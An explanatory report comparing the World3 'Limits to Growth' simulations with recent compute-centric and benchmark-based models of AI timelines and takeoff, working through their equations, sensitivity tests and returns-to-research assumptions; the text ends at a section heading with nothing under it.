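# What the 1970s world models teach about quantitative models of AI futures

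## The world models of the 1970s and the models of AI futures

A world model is a computer simulation of global population, economy, resources and environment. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the first, World2, in 1971. His former student Dennis Meadows led a team that enlarged it into World3, and *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to the general public. In both models, if policies and habits do not change, industrial society grows past what the planet can support and then declines, within about a century.

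Since 2020 a small number of researchers have built models of when artificial intelligence (AI) could do most or all of the mental work that people now do, and how fast change would be around that point. Like World3, these models combine feedback loops, sparse data and the modellers' judgement to project conditions nobody has observed. World3 has drawn fifty years of criticism, some sound and some mistaken, which can help readers judge which objections to the AI models matter.

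### From the Club of Rome to World3

The demand for a world model came from the Club of Rome, a private association that grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968. The Italian industrial manager Aurelio Peccei had invited thirty scientists, economists, industrialists and civil servants. The members believed that poverty, pollution, urban sprawl and inflation made one another worse, and that institutions could no longer cope with them one at a time. By 1970 they had a project, the Predicament of Mankind, but no method for it. Forrester attended their meeting in Bern on 29 June 1970. According to his account, reprinted in *Groping in the Dark* (Meadows, Richardson and Bruckmann, 1982), the group still had no way to treat the major parts of the world system together.

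Forrester had worked on automatic control and built digital computers before he moved to MIT's management school in 1956. There, as American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) recounts, he traced waves of hiring and layoffs to managers who reacted too late or too strongly to changes in sales. He named his modeling method system dynamics and applied it to companies, then to cities. He sketched a version for the world on the flight home from Bern.

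Three weeks later Forrester had a working model to show. Club members came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 20 July for ten days of study, and their executive committee then set up a one-year research programme at MIT. The Volkswagen Foundation paid for it, and *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) gives the amount as $250,000. Forrester stayed outside the programme and developed his own model into World2. Meadows's team of seventeen started from World2 and finished its study in about eighteen months.

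World2 has only five stocks, which Hecox lists as population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution. The version in Wolfram's *World2* instead has total capital and the fraction of it in agriculture, which gives the same information. Forrester checked his relationships by running the model from 1900 to 1970 and comparing the curves with history, then ran it to 2100 under various policies. World3 breaks these quantities down much further, but Hecox reports that by the summer of 1971 the team's revisions had made no major difference to the crises that the model forecast.

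### One stock over one year

System dynamics treats a system as a set of stocks (quantities that accumulate, such as people or machines) and flows (the rates at which the stocks fill and drain). For every stock the computer repeats one piece of bookkeeping:

> new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow)

Take World3's stock of industrial capital, meaning factories and machines. Investment is the inflow and depreciation the outflow. WorldDynamics, a present-day software version of World3, lists the equations behind the two flows. In words:

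> output = capital × share not needed to obtain resources × share in use ÷ capital-output ratio
>
> investment = output × share reinvested in industry
>
> depreciation = capital ÷ average lifetime of capital

The software company Wolfram distributes another edition of the model, with default values for its components. By default, industrial capital lasts 14 years on average (*S_Avg_Life_Ind_Cap*) and the capital-output ratio is 3 (*S_Ind_Cap_Out_Ratio*), so three units of capital yield one unit of output a year.

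The remaining numbers are round figures for illustration. The example starts with 1,000 units of capital, all of it in use and 5 percent of it in mines and wells, and industry reinvests 30 percent of its output. Output is 1,000 × 0.95 ÷ 3, or about 317 units. Investment is 95 units and depreciation is about 71. After a one-year time step, the capital stock is 1,000 + 1 × (95 − 71) = 1,024 units.

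The larger stock produces more output the next year, which allows more investment, which enlarges the stock again. On its own, this positive feedback loop gives exponential growth, here of 2.4 percent a year. Depreciation forms a negative loop, since more capital also means more capital wearing out. In the example, the positive loop is stronger.

This growth can reverse. As deposits run down, World3 moves a growing share of capital into extraction. If half of the 1,000 units go there and nothing else changes, output drops to 167 units and investment to 50. Depreciation stays at 71, so the stock shrinks to 979. With these figures, the stock starts to shrink once extraction takes more than about 29 percent of capital. The same equations that produced growth then produce decline, without any dramatic event, because extraction takes too large a share of capital.

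The remaining ingredient is delay, which makes overshoot possible because a quantity can keep rising after the conditions that supported it have gone. Some delay is built into capital, since thirteen fourteenths of the factories would still be standing after a year without investment. Other delays are explicit. Pollution in World3 passes through three intermediate stages before it takes effect, and family size responds to rising income only after a social adjustment that, in the team's estimate, may take a generation or two.

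### What World3 contains

World3 has five sectors. Population and capital tend to grow exponentially, and agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution hold them back. By American Scientist's count, the program has about 150 equations, of which only 12 are level equations, one for each main stock, and 21 are rate equations for the flows. Going by the list at WorldDynamics, the twelve stocks are four age groups of people, industrial and service capital, farmland in use, land that could become farmland, land under cities and industry, soil fertility, non-renewable resources, and persistent pollution.

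The other equations are auxiliary equations, which carry information from one part of the model to another. Modellers exercise most of their judgement in writing these. Levels and rates have to obey conservation, so population changes only through births and deaths, but an auxiliary equation can take almost any form the modeller likes. In World3, for example, life expectancy is a normal value multiplied by four factors, for food, health services, pollution and crowding. The modellers could equally have added the factors, which could give very different results. The equations also use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values, each of which the modellers had to find in data or estimate.

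Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that this evidence was uneven. They had decent evidence for resource use per person, which they drew as an S-shaped curve against income, with the average American of 1970 using about seven times the world average. Data on steel consumption across countries supported the curve's shape. They had almost no global evidence for the effect of pollution on length of life. They tried several curves, found that the choice did not substantially change the general course of the model, and settled on one in which ten times the pollution of 1970 has almost no effect on lifespan and a hundred times has a large effect.

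The team also left a lot out to keep the model understandable. World3 has no countries or international trade, and it has only one generalised resource and one class of long-lived pollutants. It has no variable for technology either, because the team saw no way to combine birth control pills, high-yield grain and oil rigs into one quantity. Users enter a technology or policy by hand, often through a switch that replaces one value with another from a chosen year. Wolfram's edition sets the switch for the lifetime of capital to the year 4000, about nineteen centuries after the run ends, so it has no effect unless the user chooses an earlier year.

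### The standard run

The standard run is World3's output with every parameter at its default. It assumes that human values and the workings of the world economy will stay much as they were over the previous hundred years.

The run starts in 1900 with 1.6 billion people and reaches 3.5 billion in 1970, as birth rates fall slowly and death rates fall faster. Industrial output, food and services per person all rise, broadly matching the historical record. About 95 percent of the resources of 1900 are still in the ground in 1970. The team assumed these would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use, an estimate they considered optimistic.

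Because the rate of use is growing, a 250-year supply will run out much sooner. If use grows by 4 percent a year (an illustrative figure), the supply lasts about 60 years, and doubling it adds only another 16. In the standard run, extraction therefore absorbs more and more capital, as in the example above, until investment no longer covers depreciation and the industrial base collapses. Services decline with it, and so does farming, which by then depends on industry for fertiliser, pesticides and energy. Population keeps rising at first, because so many people are young and family habits change slowly, then falls when the lack of food and health care drives up the death rate. Growth turns to decline in the first half of the twenty-first century, and by the end of the run in 2100, both population and industrial output per person are well below their peaks.

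The team then doubled the resources. Industry grew larger before it stopped growing, but it released pollution faster than the environment could absorb it, so pollution and hunger caused the decline instead of resource scarcity. Another run added enough recycling to cut the new raw materials needed per unit of output to a quarter from 1975 on. This removed the resource shortages, but pollution still ended the growth. Ten years later, in reply to readers who remembered only the collapse, Meadows and colleagues pointed out that *The Limits to Growth* contains fourteen runs. In one that the team favoured, recycling, pollution control and social policies that stabilise population and industry let the world settle at about six billion people with roughly the European standard of living of the time.

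The team claimed to know the behaviour mode, the general shape of a path, but not its dates and levels, so they left the vertical scales off their graphs. They compared the problem to a ball thrown into the air. Anyone can tell that it will come down, but saying when and where takes far more information. Yet they also made a claim about timing when they wrote that growth would "certainly stop within the next century" if the system did not change.

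### Three kinds of AI model

The models of AI futures fall into three groups, with some overlap. Compute-centric takeoff models start from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI system. Economic models trace how automation affects production and investment across the economy. Timeline models extrapolate the trend on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to estimate when AI will reach some milestone.

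For most of them, the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a step towards it. Davidson, who built his model while working for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as an AI that can readily perform every cognitive task as well as a human professional. The dates in the table come from *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reviews earlier models before presenting its own.

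| Model | Date | Authors | Main inputs | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Compute needed to match the training of a human brain; growth of compute; progress in algorithms | Date of AGI: median 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model | 2023 | Davidson | Compute needed for AGI and for partial automation; research spending; AI's share of research | Years from 20 to 100 percent automation; AGI in 2040 with the author's settings |
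| GATE | 2025 | Epoch AI, a research institute | Compute needed for AGI; automation of tasks; investment | Path of automation and of the economy; AGI in 2034 with median settings |
| AI 2027 timelines model | April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Trend in the length of coding tasks that AI completes; speed-up of research by AI | Date of a superhuman coder: medians of 2027 to 2028 |
| AI Futures Model | December 2025 | AI Futures Project | The same trend; compute, labour and the quality of AI's research judgement | Dates from full coding automation to superintelligence; 2032 for the superhuman coder |

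Cotra's report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and the year in which that much would be available. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so she converted progress in algorithms into an equivalent gain in compute. The combined measure, effective compute, is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer that triples its hardware and halves the computation its algorithms need raises its effective compute sixfold.

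Davidson also measures the distance to AGI in effective compute. His median estimate is that AGI requires 10³⁶ arithmetic operations with 2020 algorithms. His best guess is that this is 10,000 times the effective compute needed for an AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In his model, takeoff is the time it takes to cross that gap. He expects effective compute to grow more than fivefold a year during this period, and perhaps a hundredfold. Takeoff would last nearly six years at fivefold annual growth and two years at hundredfold growth.

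So a great deal hangs on what drives the yearly increase. Cotra had let hardware and algorithms improve at steady rates. Davidson made them depend on research, with an equation from economics for semi-endogenous growth: growth that needs ever more research input because ideas get harder to find. A simple form of it is

> growth rate of efficiency = constant × research input ÷ efficiency^β

where β is a positive number that expresses how fast the difficulty mounts. Suppose β is 1 and a fixed staff doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in the first year. The next doubling takes that staff two years and the one after it four. To keep up one doubling a year, the laboratory has to double its staff every year as well.

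Once AI does part of the research in this equation, better algorithms increase the research input, which improves the algorithms further. A negative loop counteracts this positive one, because each advance makes the next harder. The speed of takeoff depends on which loop is stronger. The industrial core of World3 has a similar structure, in which capital creates more capital but each ton of ore extracted makes the next more expensive to extract. The negative loop dominates in World3's standard run, while the positive loop dominates in the faster runs of the AI models, at least until those runs end.

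AI Futures Project sets the requirement for AGI from benchmark results rather than from the brain. It relies on time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds at half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In METR's own simple extrapolation, the horizon grows exponentially over calendar time. Both AI Futures Project models adjust this trend for changes in the supply of compute and labour, for AI's own contribution to AI research, and for the possibility that successive doublings get easier or harder. The group still has to guess how long a horizon amounts to full automation of coding.

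### Where the two sets of models differ

Davidson traces his model to Cotra's report and to growth economics, and he does not mention World3 in his summary. The comparison is this report's own. It is based on how the models work and does not claim that one set descends from the other. Modelers in both groups do defend their models in much the same way. Meadows and colleagues argued that the alternative to a model built on partial knowledge is a mental model built on the same partial knowledge, which nobody can inspect. AI Futures Project likewise presents its model as a way to set out openly what its members would otherwise weigh in their heads.

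World3 covers two centuries, and its main processes take decades. The AI models deal with changes that may take a few years or less. Davidson put the probability of a takeoff lasting under one year at about 15 percent, and under five years at about 60 percent. Faster change leaves less time to react. A government that doubted the standard run in 1972 could wait a decade for better data, and the runs with delayed policies give an idea of the harm that waiting would do. In a one-year takeoff, the better data would arrive only while the takeoff was happening. The timescales differ less for the date at which takeoff begins. Eli Lifland, one of the AI Futures modellers, puts his median in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085, a gap of about five decades, which is similar to the timescale of World3's main processes.

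The AI models also treat uncertainty differently from World3. World3 is deterministic, so one set of inputs gives one path, and each of the fourteen published runs shows the result of different assumptions, with no probability attached. The AI modellers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which the computer runs the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from ranges the modeller has chosen, to produce a distribution of results. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Model gives a 26 percent chance that superintelligence follows full coding automation within a year. He raised this to 30 percent in his own forecast to allow for things the model omits, and Davidson adjusted his simulated probabilities for similar reasons. Sampling improves on a single curve because it shows how much the results vary with the inputs, but every run uses the same equations, so sampling does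 not account for mistakes in them.

Evidence also arrives faster for the AI models. World3 used annual statistics and comparisons between countries in single years, such as nutrition in 1953 or steel use in 1968, and the important part of its projection lay thirty or more years ahead. AI developers release new systems every few months, and each release adds a point to the benchmark trend. The forecasts from some of the AI models have already changed a lot as a result. The Full Takeoff Model gave 2040 with Davidson's original settings, and gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer figures for compute and algorithms.

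Even when new data arrive quickly, forecasts still depend on modeling choices. Between April and December 2025, AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and it said that rewriting the model contributed more to the change than the new evidence from those eight months.

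## Results that depend on a few uncertain numbers

Most of World3's 400 or more inputs hardly affect its results, but a few, mainly in the industrial sector, affect them greatly. The modellers knew some of these few only roughly. Meadows's team tested the model by changing values by hand and looking at the new curves but, as American Scientist notes, did not statistically analyse the errors in the inputs. Others soon tested the model more systematically.

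### Changes of 10 percent in World3

In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh published a sensitivity analysis of World3, measuring how much the model's output changes when its inputs do. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) reports that Vermeulen and de Jongh changed one parameter at a time by a small percentage and compared the percentage changes in the main variables. Three of the parameters with the largest effects were industrial: the capital-output ratio, the average lifetime of capital and the share of industrial output that goes to consumption. The others concerned life expectancy, fertility and farmland.

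Vermeulen and de Jongh then changed several of these parameters together, by 10 percent each, from 1975 on. In one version they raised the capital-output ratio and the consumption share and shortened the lifetime of capital. In another they moved all three in the opposite direction. In two more, they also changed the length of reproductive life and desired family size. They reported that changing just three parameters by 10 percent was enough to avert the collapse of world population.

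The earlier example of 1,000 units of industrial capital helps explain how such small changes can matter so much. Investment there was 95 units a year and depreciation 71, so capital grew by 2.4 percent. If consumption takes 40 percent of output, raising that share by a tenth, to 44 percent, cuts reinvestment from 30 percent of output to 26. Raising the capital-output ratio from 3 to 3.3 as well lowers output to 288 units and investment to 75. Shortening the lifetime of capital from 14 years to 12.6 raises depreciation to 79. With all three changes, capital shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year. If all three go the other way, investment is 120 units, depreciation is 65 and capital grows by 5.5 percent a year.

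Industrial growth is the difference between investment and depreciation, which are both much larger than growth itself, so modest changes to each can cancel growth or double it. The arithmetic suggests that the version with less investment and faster wear is the one that averted the collapse, because it almost stops industrial growth. Meadows and colleagues had avoided a collapse in a similar way, by setting investment equal to depreciation and limiting families to two children. Heath and colleagues class that policy as a drastic change, yet on these figures, modest errors in three estimates would have about the same effect on industrial growth as setting investment equal to depreciation.

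### Why the industrial sector matters most

Wil Thissen belonged to a group at Eindhoven University of Technology that applied control engineering methods to World2 and World3. The group wanted to find out which of the modellers' assumptions produced the results, not to dispute those assumptions.

A test in Thissen (1976), *Guidelines and Tools for Understanding Dynamic Models*, compares the effects of raising two parameters by a third. Raising the industrial capital-output ratio from 3 to 4 caused large changes in the other sectors, while raising the half-life of pollution from 1.5 to 2 had almost no effect outside the pollution sector. In the example above, a capital-output ratio of 4 cuts investment to 71 units a year, the same as depreciation, so growth stops.

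Thissen also changed the stocks themselves. When he doubled industrial capital in 1970, the paths of capital and pollution changed considerably, though population hardly responded during the growth phase. When he multiplied pollution by ten in the same year, the changes were minor and confined to the first decade. In World2 he held one stock at a time constant from 1970 on. Population and pollution levelled off within a few years when capital was constant, but capital and resources followed almost the same paths as before when population was constant. He compared the capital and resource sector to a central power station for the whole model.

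He could then reduce the sector to two equations, which hold once less than half of the original resources remain. In words, with b, c and d as positive constants:

> yearly change in capital = b × capital × resources − c × capital
>
> yearly change in resources = −d × capital × resources

Capital grows while resources exceed c ÷ b and shrinks once they fall below that level. Resources can only fall, because nothing in the second equation adds to them. If capital is still growing when these equations begin to apply, it must therefore peak and then decline. If b were 10 percent lower and c 10 percent higher, c ÷ b would be 22 percent higher. Capital would still peak, but earlier and at a lower level.

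This seems to conflict with the collapse that Vermeulen and de Jongh averted, but their run may have ended before the decline began. Thissen showed that, under standard conditions, World3's resource use is roughly proportional to industrial output. If output had stayed at its 1970 level, the world would have used about 52 percent of its 250-year supply of resources by 2100. World3 would then only just have entered the range in which Thissen's two equations apply. On this rough calculation, slower industrial growth delays the decline until after the run ends but doesn't remove its cause.

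Thissen (1976), *Investigations into the World3 Model*, traced growth followed by decline to only a few assumptions in the capital and resource sector. This also helped with choosing policy. Thissen (1978), *Investigations into the World3 Model*, reported that a much simpler and less far-reaching policy than the Meadows team recommended would do much to stabilise the model. A parameter that makes a forecast unreliable can also be a good place to intervene, if someone can change it in the real world.

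### Behaviour modes as a defence

The modellers' answer to such tests was that they were "interested only in the broad behavior modes" of population and capital (*The Limits to Growth*, quoted in Turner 2008). If the finding is that growth overshoots and then collapses, it is not refuted by a test in which the peak moves by twenty years, but a test in which the collapse disappears is more serious because the behaviour mode itself has changed.

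Heath and colleagues ran World3 a million times in a Monte Carlo simulation. Where they could, they took the range for each input from the data that Meadows's team had used. For other parameters, they assigned a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) based on how many sources Meadows's team had. It was 5 to 10 percent of the parameter's value for three or more sources, and 15 to 20 percent for a single source or intuition alone. They admitted that these standard deviations were essentially arbitrary.

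The levels varied widely between runs. The standard deviation of world population reached about 1.5 billion, against a peak of about 7 billion in the standard run. The middle 90 percent of runs spanned 3.76 billion people in 2030. But in more than 95 percent of the runs, the curves had nearly the same shape. A small number of runs reached 2100 without a sudden fall in population or resources.

Both results can be true because Vermeulen and de Jongh chose three changes that all pushed industrial growth in the same direction. If the errors in the three parameters are independent and each has a standard deviation of 10 percent, there is about a 0.4 percent chance that all three are off by at least 10 percent in the required directions. Other combinations could also avert the collapse, but random errors usually partly cancel out.

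Heath and colleagues assumed that all the errors were independent. If the same faulty statistics or the same mistaken view of industry lay behind several estimates, the errors would tend to occur together, and runs without a collapse would be more common. Their simulation also held the parameters fixed for the whole run, so it did not cover changes like those that Vermeulen and de Jongh introduced in 1975. Within these limits, the simulation supports the modellers' defence. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) also support it in *Recalibration of limits to growth*. They adjusted the parameters of a 2005 version of World3 to fit later data and still got overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later.

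The modellers could reasonably argue that the shape of their projections was more reliable than the numbers, but their claim that growth would stop within a century depended on some of those numbers. Whether the decline comes before or after 2100 depends on how fast industry grows, and modest changes to the industrial parameters can alter that rate a great deal.

### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

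AI Futures Project writes that only some of the parameter values in its December 2025 model have an empirical basis and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The results of each of the model's three stages depend heavily on a few inputs.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a company trying to build AGI. The predicted date for the automated coder depends on the adjusted METR trend and on the group's guess at the time horizon full automation requires.

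Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modellers, is unsure whether a horizon of one month at 80 percent success would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years. A hundred years is 1,200 times as long as a month, or a little over ten doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it did in the most recent data he considers, requiring the longer horizon delays the date by about three and a half years. Slower doublings would delay it further.

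The shape of the trend matters even more with Kokotajlo's settings. He assumes superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. With ordinary exponential growth and everything else unchanged, full coding automation comes five years later, in 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, it comes in 2030. Each of these dates is consistent with some reading of the same benchmark trend.

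The group has a theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth. If AI will one day outperform people on coding tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite, and a steady exponential never reaches infinity. But this doesn't establish when the trend should start to bend upwards. Kokotajlo suspects that the recent speed-up came instead from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that companies cannot sustain. He also doubts that he should leave the required horizon unchanged when he changes the shape of the trend, because both assumptions depend on the same idea of what a horizon means.

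Some other inputs have smaller effects. When the group compared the new model with its previous one, it found that counting the compute used for experiments delayed the forecast arrival of the superhuman coder by about a year. Slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and staff added about another year.

The second stage covers what the group calls research taste, or skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from their results. The stage ends when an AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all the work of AI software research. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is at the start and how quickly that taste improves. No one has a long series of measurements of research taste, so the group estimates its rate of improvement from how quickly AI has moved through the human range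 on other measures, which may not be a good guide to this one.

In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers. The stage can end with superintelligence, defined here as an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In some simulations this takes months. In others, self-improvement slows down and further progress has to wait for more compute. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on this stage than on the date of automated coding. He does not expect much evidence about takeoff within a year, and he thinks disagreements over how to model it matter more at present than parameter values.

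### Returns to research

Whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down depends largely on one quantity, the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative research input quadruples efficiency. In Davidson's equation for research, r is 1 divided by the difficulty exponent β.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware, and that research input grows in proportion to the level of software. When software becomes twice as efficient, twice as much research gets done each year. But the next doubling also needs more research than the last one, by a factor of 2^(1/r). The time it takes therefore changes by

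> 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is exactly 1, the extra research and the extra difficulty cancel out, and every doubling takes equally long. Each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last if r is 1.2, and 1.19 times as long if r is 0.8. These small differences compound. The table shows their effect over ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, assuming the first doubling takes six months.

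| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Doubling time after ten doublings, relative to the first | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 3.1 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 5.66 | 12.3 years |

After ten doublings, the pace is about three times what it was at the start if r is 1.2, and less than a fifth if r is 0.8. With r at 1.2, the formula allows any number of doublings within about four and a half years, because the doubling times get shorter and add up to a finite total. Real progress cannot continue that far, so the AI Futures Model includes a limit to intelligence. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes longer than the one before, indefinitely.

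AI Futures Project's own estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so they don't settle which case applies. Its AI 2027 model used values of 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. With those values, each doubling takes 0.64 or 0.78 times as long as the last, and the ten doublings in the table would take 1.4 or 2.1 years, respectively. The group had worked out r crudely from its estimate of how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next.

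For the December model, it estimated the same kind of ratio from three inputs: how much more the best researchers get out of each experiment than the median researcher, how fast AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how fast new ideas get harder to find. With median values, if only taste improves, each doubling takes about 20 percent longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.79. These are doublings of the boost that AI gives to research, not of software efficiency, so the match with the table is loose. But the test is the same, and the median result moved from acceleration to slowdown.

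The spread around that median is wide. Successive doublings get faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent they speed up at least as sharply as in the AI 2027 model. A median at which doublings slow down therefore does not rule out rapid self-improvement. Progress in the complete model is also faster than taste alone would suggest, because the model includes growth in compute and some continuing benefit from automated coding.

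According to AI Futures Project, Davidson and a co-author, Houlden, start instead from the trend in how efficiently AI systems reach a given level of performance. They then adjust their estimates upwards, because better algorithms also make systems more capable with the same compute. AI Futures Project considers research taste a better guide, since it expects taste to drive most of the improvement once AI runs the research. The efficiency trend has the advantage that people have measured it for some time, but in that period human researchers did most of the work and companies kept adding hardware. The trend therefore isn't direct evidence of what AI researchers would achieve with a fixed supply of hardware.

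This uncertainty is more serious than the uncertainty about dates in World3. With independent errors in its parameters, World3 nearly always gives growth followed by decline. In the AI Futures Model, self-improvement accelerates in some runs and slows in others, and both outcomes are common. Its developers publish probabilities for the different outcomes, which is more appropriate than claiming that only the timing is in doubt.

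### Whether labour can replace compute

The table assumes that twice as much AI labour means twice as much research. AI research also needs experiments, which use compute. A laboratory whose software improves can run many more AI researchers on its hardware, but they would compete for that same hardware to test their ideas.

Economists describe this problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and experiment compute start out equally important, and labour then grows a hundredfold while experiment compute stays the same. In a standard production function, research input rises about thirtyfold if the elasticity is 2, because labour can replace much of the experimentation. It rises tenfold if the elasticity is 1. If the elasticity is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it above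 twice its original level.

This changes the r needed for self-improvement to accelerate. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, each doubling of software multiplies research input by only the square root of 2, an increase of about 41 percent. If r is 1.2, each doubling then takes 1.26 times as long as the last, rather than 0.89 times, and progress slows down. To keep the pace constant, r would have to be 2. An estimate of r is therefore of little use for predicting takeoff without an estimate of how well labour can replace compute.

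The AI Futures Model deals with this partly by separating coding from taste. Better coding lets a project run experiments faster, but this helps less as compute becomes the main constraint. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep raising output even when the project can't run more of them. This is why the group tests for acceleration using taste alone.

Lifland suggests that a company with a vast supply of AI labour could also get around the constraint by shifting to research that needs fewer experiments. The model leaves this out, and he treats it as a reason to expect a somewhat faster takeoff. His argument is plausible because past researchers had little reason to save compute by using enormous amounts of labour, but that also means there is little evidence on how well it would work. Kokotajlo has a doubt in the other direction, which is that experiments also take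 time and the model does not yet treat limits on speed as a separate obstacle.

### Low forecasts

Forecasts of small effects depend on uncertain numbers too. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little to growth over the next decade, arrives at his estimate by multiplying a few shares and savings. In outline:

> productivity gain = share of work that AI could do × share of that work where using it pays × average cost saving

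Suppose, for illustration, that AI could do 20 percent of the economy's work, that using it will be profitable within ten years for a quarter of that work, and that it cuts the cost of the work by 15 percent. The gain is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent over the decade, which is less than 0.1 percent a year. If using AI is profitable for half of the work it could do instead of a quarter, the gain doubles to 1.5 percent. If all three original figures double, the gain is 6 percent.

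A low value for the share of work that AI could do is as much a judgement about future technology as a high value for r. Multiplying it by other factors below 1 quickly gives a small number, which can look cautious. Anyone who expects AI to improve fast will enter a larger share and get a larger gain from the same formula.

A product is less sensitive to errors than a feedback loop. If each of the three factors is 10 percent too low, the true gain is 1 percent instead of 0.75. In the capital example, three changes of the same size turned growth of 2.4 percent a year into a slow decline. Acemoglu's method avoids this instability because it contains no loop in which AI speeds up its own development or the investment behind it. Better estimates of the three factors would not show whether leaving out the loop is realistic, because that is a question about the equations.

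## Conclusions built into the equations

Some results follow from a model's equations whatever numbers go into them, which is not a fault in itself. For example, the equations of motion predict that a ball thrown into the air will come down because they include gravity, for which physicists have plenty of independent evidence. But the builders of World3 and of models of AI futures often had little evidence to guide their choice of equation, and sometimes chose one because it was the simplest available.

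### A fixed stock and growing use

*The Limits to Growth* uses chromium to show what exponential growth does to a fixed supply. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes, and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year. At that rate the reserves would last about 420 years, their static lifetime. But use was growing by 2.6 percent a year. If use grows at a rate g, total use over T years is

> total use = present yearly use × (e^(gT) − 1) ÷ g

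Setting this equal to the reserves and solving for T gives

> lifetime = ln(1 + g × static lifetime) ÷ g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For chromium, that is ln(1 + 0.026 × 420) ÷ 0.026, or about 95 years. Five times the reserves would last 154 years, so the extra four fifths of the chromium buy only 59 years. With perfect recycling, demand would still outrun supply after 235 years, because by then industry would want more chromium each year than the reserves ever held.

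The arithmetic is correct, and it holds for any one-off addition to a supply. If use grows at a rate g, multiplying the reserves by k adds at most ln(k) ÷ g years. At 2.6 percent growth, a fivefold increase adds at most 62 years. The calculation is weak because it assumes that use keeps growing at 2.6 percent until the last tonne. Meadows and colleagues knew this, and in a separate simulation where rising costs made people use less chromium, they got a lifetime of about 125 years.

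### Why World3 overshoots

A limit on its own doesn't produce overshoot. If growth slowed smoothly as it neared the limit, industry would level off just below it. Delay prevents this in World3. Suppose, for illustration, that industry grows by 3 percent a year and that 20 years pass between the moment it crosses a sustainable level and the moment growth stops. The peak is then

> peak ÷ limit = e^(growth rate × delay)

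or e^0.6, which is 1.82. Industry ends up 82 percent too large. Doubling the limit postpones the crossing by 23 years, but the peak is still 82 percent above the new limit. Slower growth or a faster response does help. With growth of 1 percent the excess is 22 percent, and with a delay of 5 years it is 16 percent.

Industry could in principle shrink back to the limit and stay there, but in World3 it declines more steeply because the time it spends above the limit lowers the limit. Used ore is not replaced, and pollution makes the soil less fertile, so by the time growth stops, the planet can support less than it could when industry first exceeded the limit.

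The same reasoning explains why the run with doubled resources ended in a pollution crisis. At the 4 percent growth in the earlier illustration, the additional resources last 16 years. By then, industry is about 1.9 times as large as it would have been when resources otherwise ran short, and releases about 1.9 times as much pollution a year. In World3, the environment also absorbs pollution more slowly as it builds up. A single increase in one supply cannot keep up with exponential growth, so growth continues until it reaches the next limit.

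This makes overshoot nearly unavoidable in World3 unless the user slows growth or intervenes early, as the team did in its stabilised runs. It also means that the doubled-resources run illustrates the view that solving one problem exposes another, but isn't independent evidence for it. The team had given the model a separate limit for pollution and no equation that would raise that limit as industry grew. Someone who thinks technology keeps raising all the limits together would reject the run's assumptions rather than its calculations.

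The premises have some independent support. Ore deposits are finite, a young population keeps growing after family size falls, and pollutants take years to travel through soil and water. How strongly rising prices and new technology counteract these limits and delays is a separate dispute.

### A choice inside one equation

Other choices are harder to notice. World3, for example, multiplies the factors that affect life expectancy instead of adding their effects. It starts from a normal value of 28 years. Suppose good health services double this and heavy pollution halves it. Multiplying gives 28 × 2 × 0.5 = 28 years. If the modellers had added the effects instead, the gain of 28 years and the loss of 14 would give 42 years. Both versions could use the same evidence on each factor, yet life expectancy would be 14 years higher in the one that adds.

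A good argument for multiplying the factors is that a population without food cannot survive on medicine. A food factor of zero brings the whole product to zero, whereas adding would let hospitals make up for starvation. But when World3 works out death rates, it treats any life expectancy below 20 years as 20 and any above 80 as 80. In the model, a population with nothing to eat therefore dies no faster than one with a life expectancy of 20.

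The floor makes the collapse milder than the multiplication alone would. It keeps the program within the range of its mortality tables and isn't based on a theory about famine. Hidden choices like this one don't always favor the authors' thesis, so a reader looking only for bias could miss them.

### An infinite time horizon after 45 months

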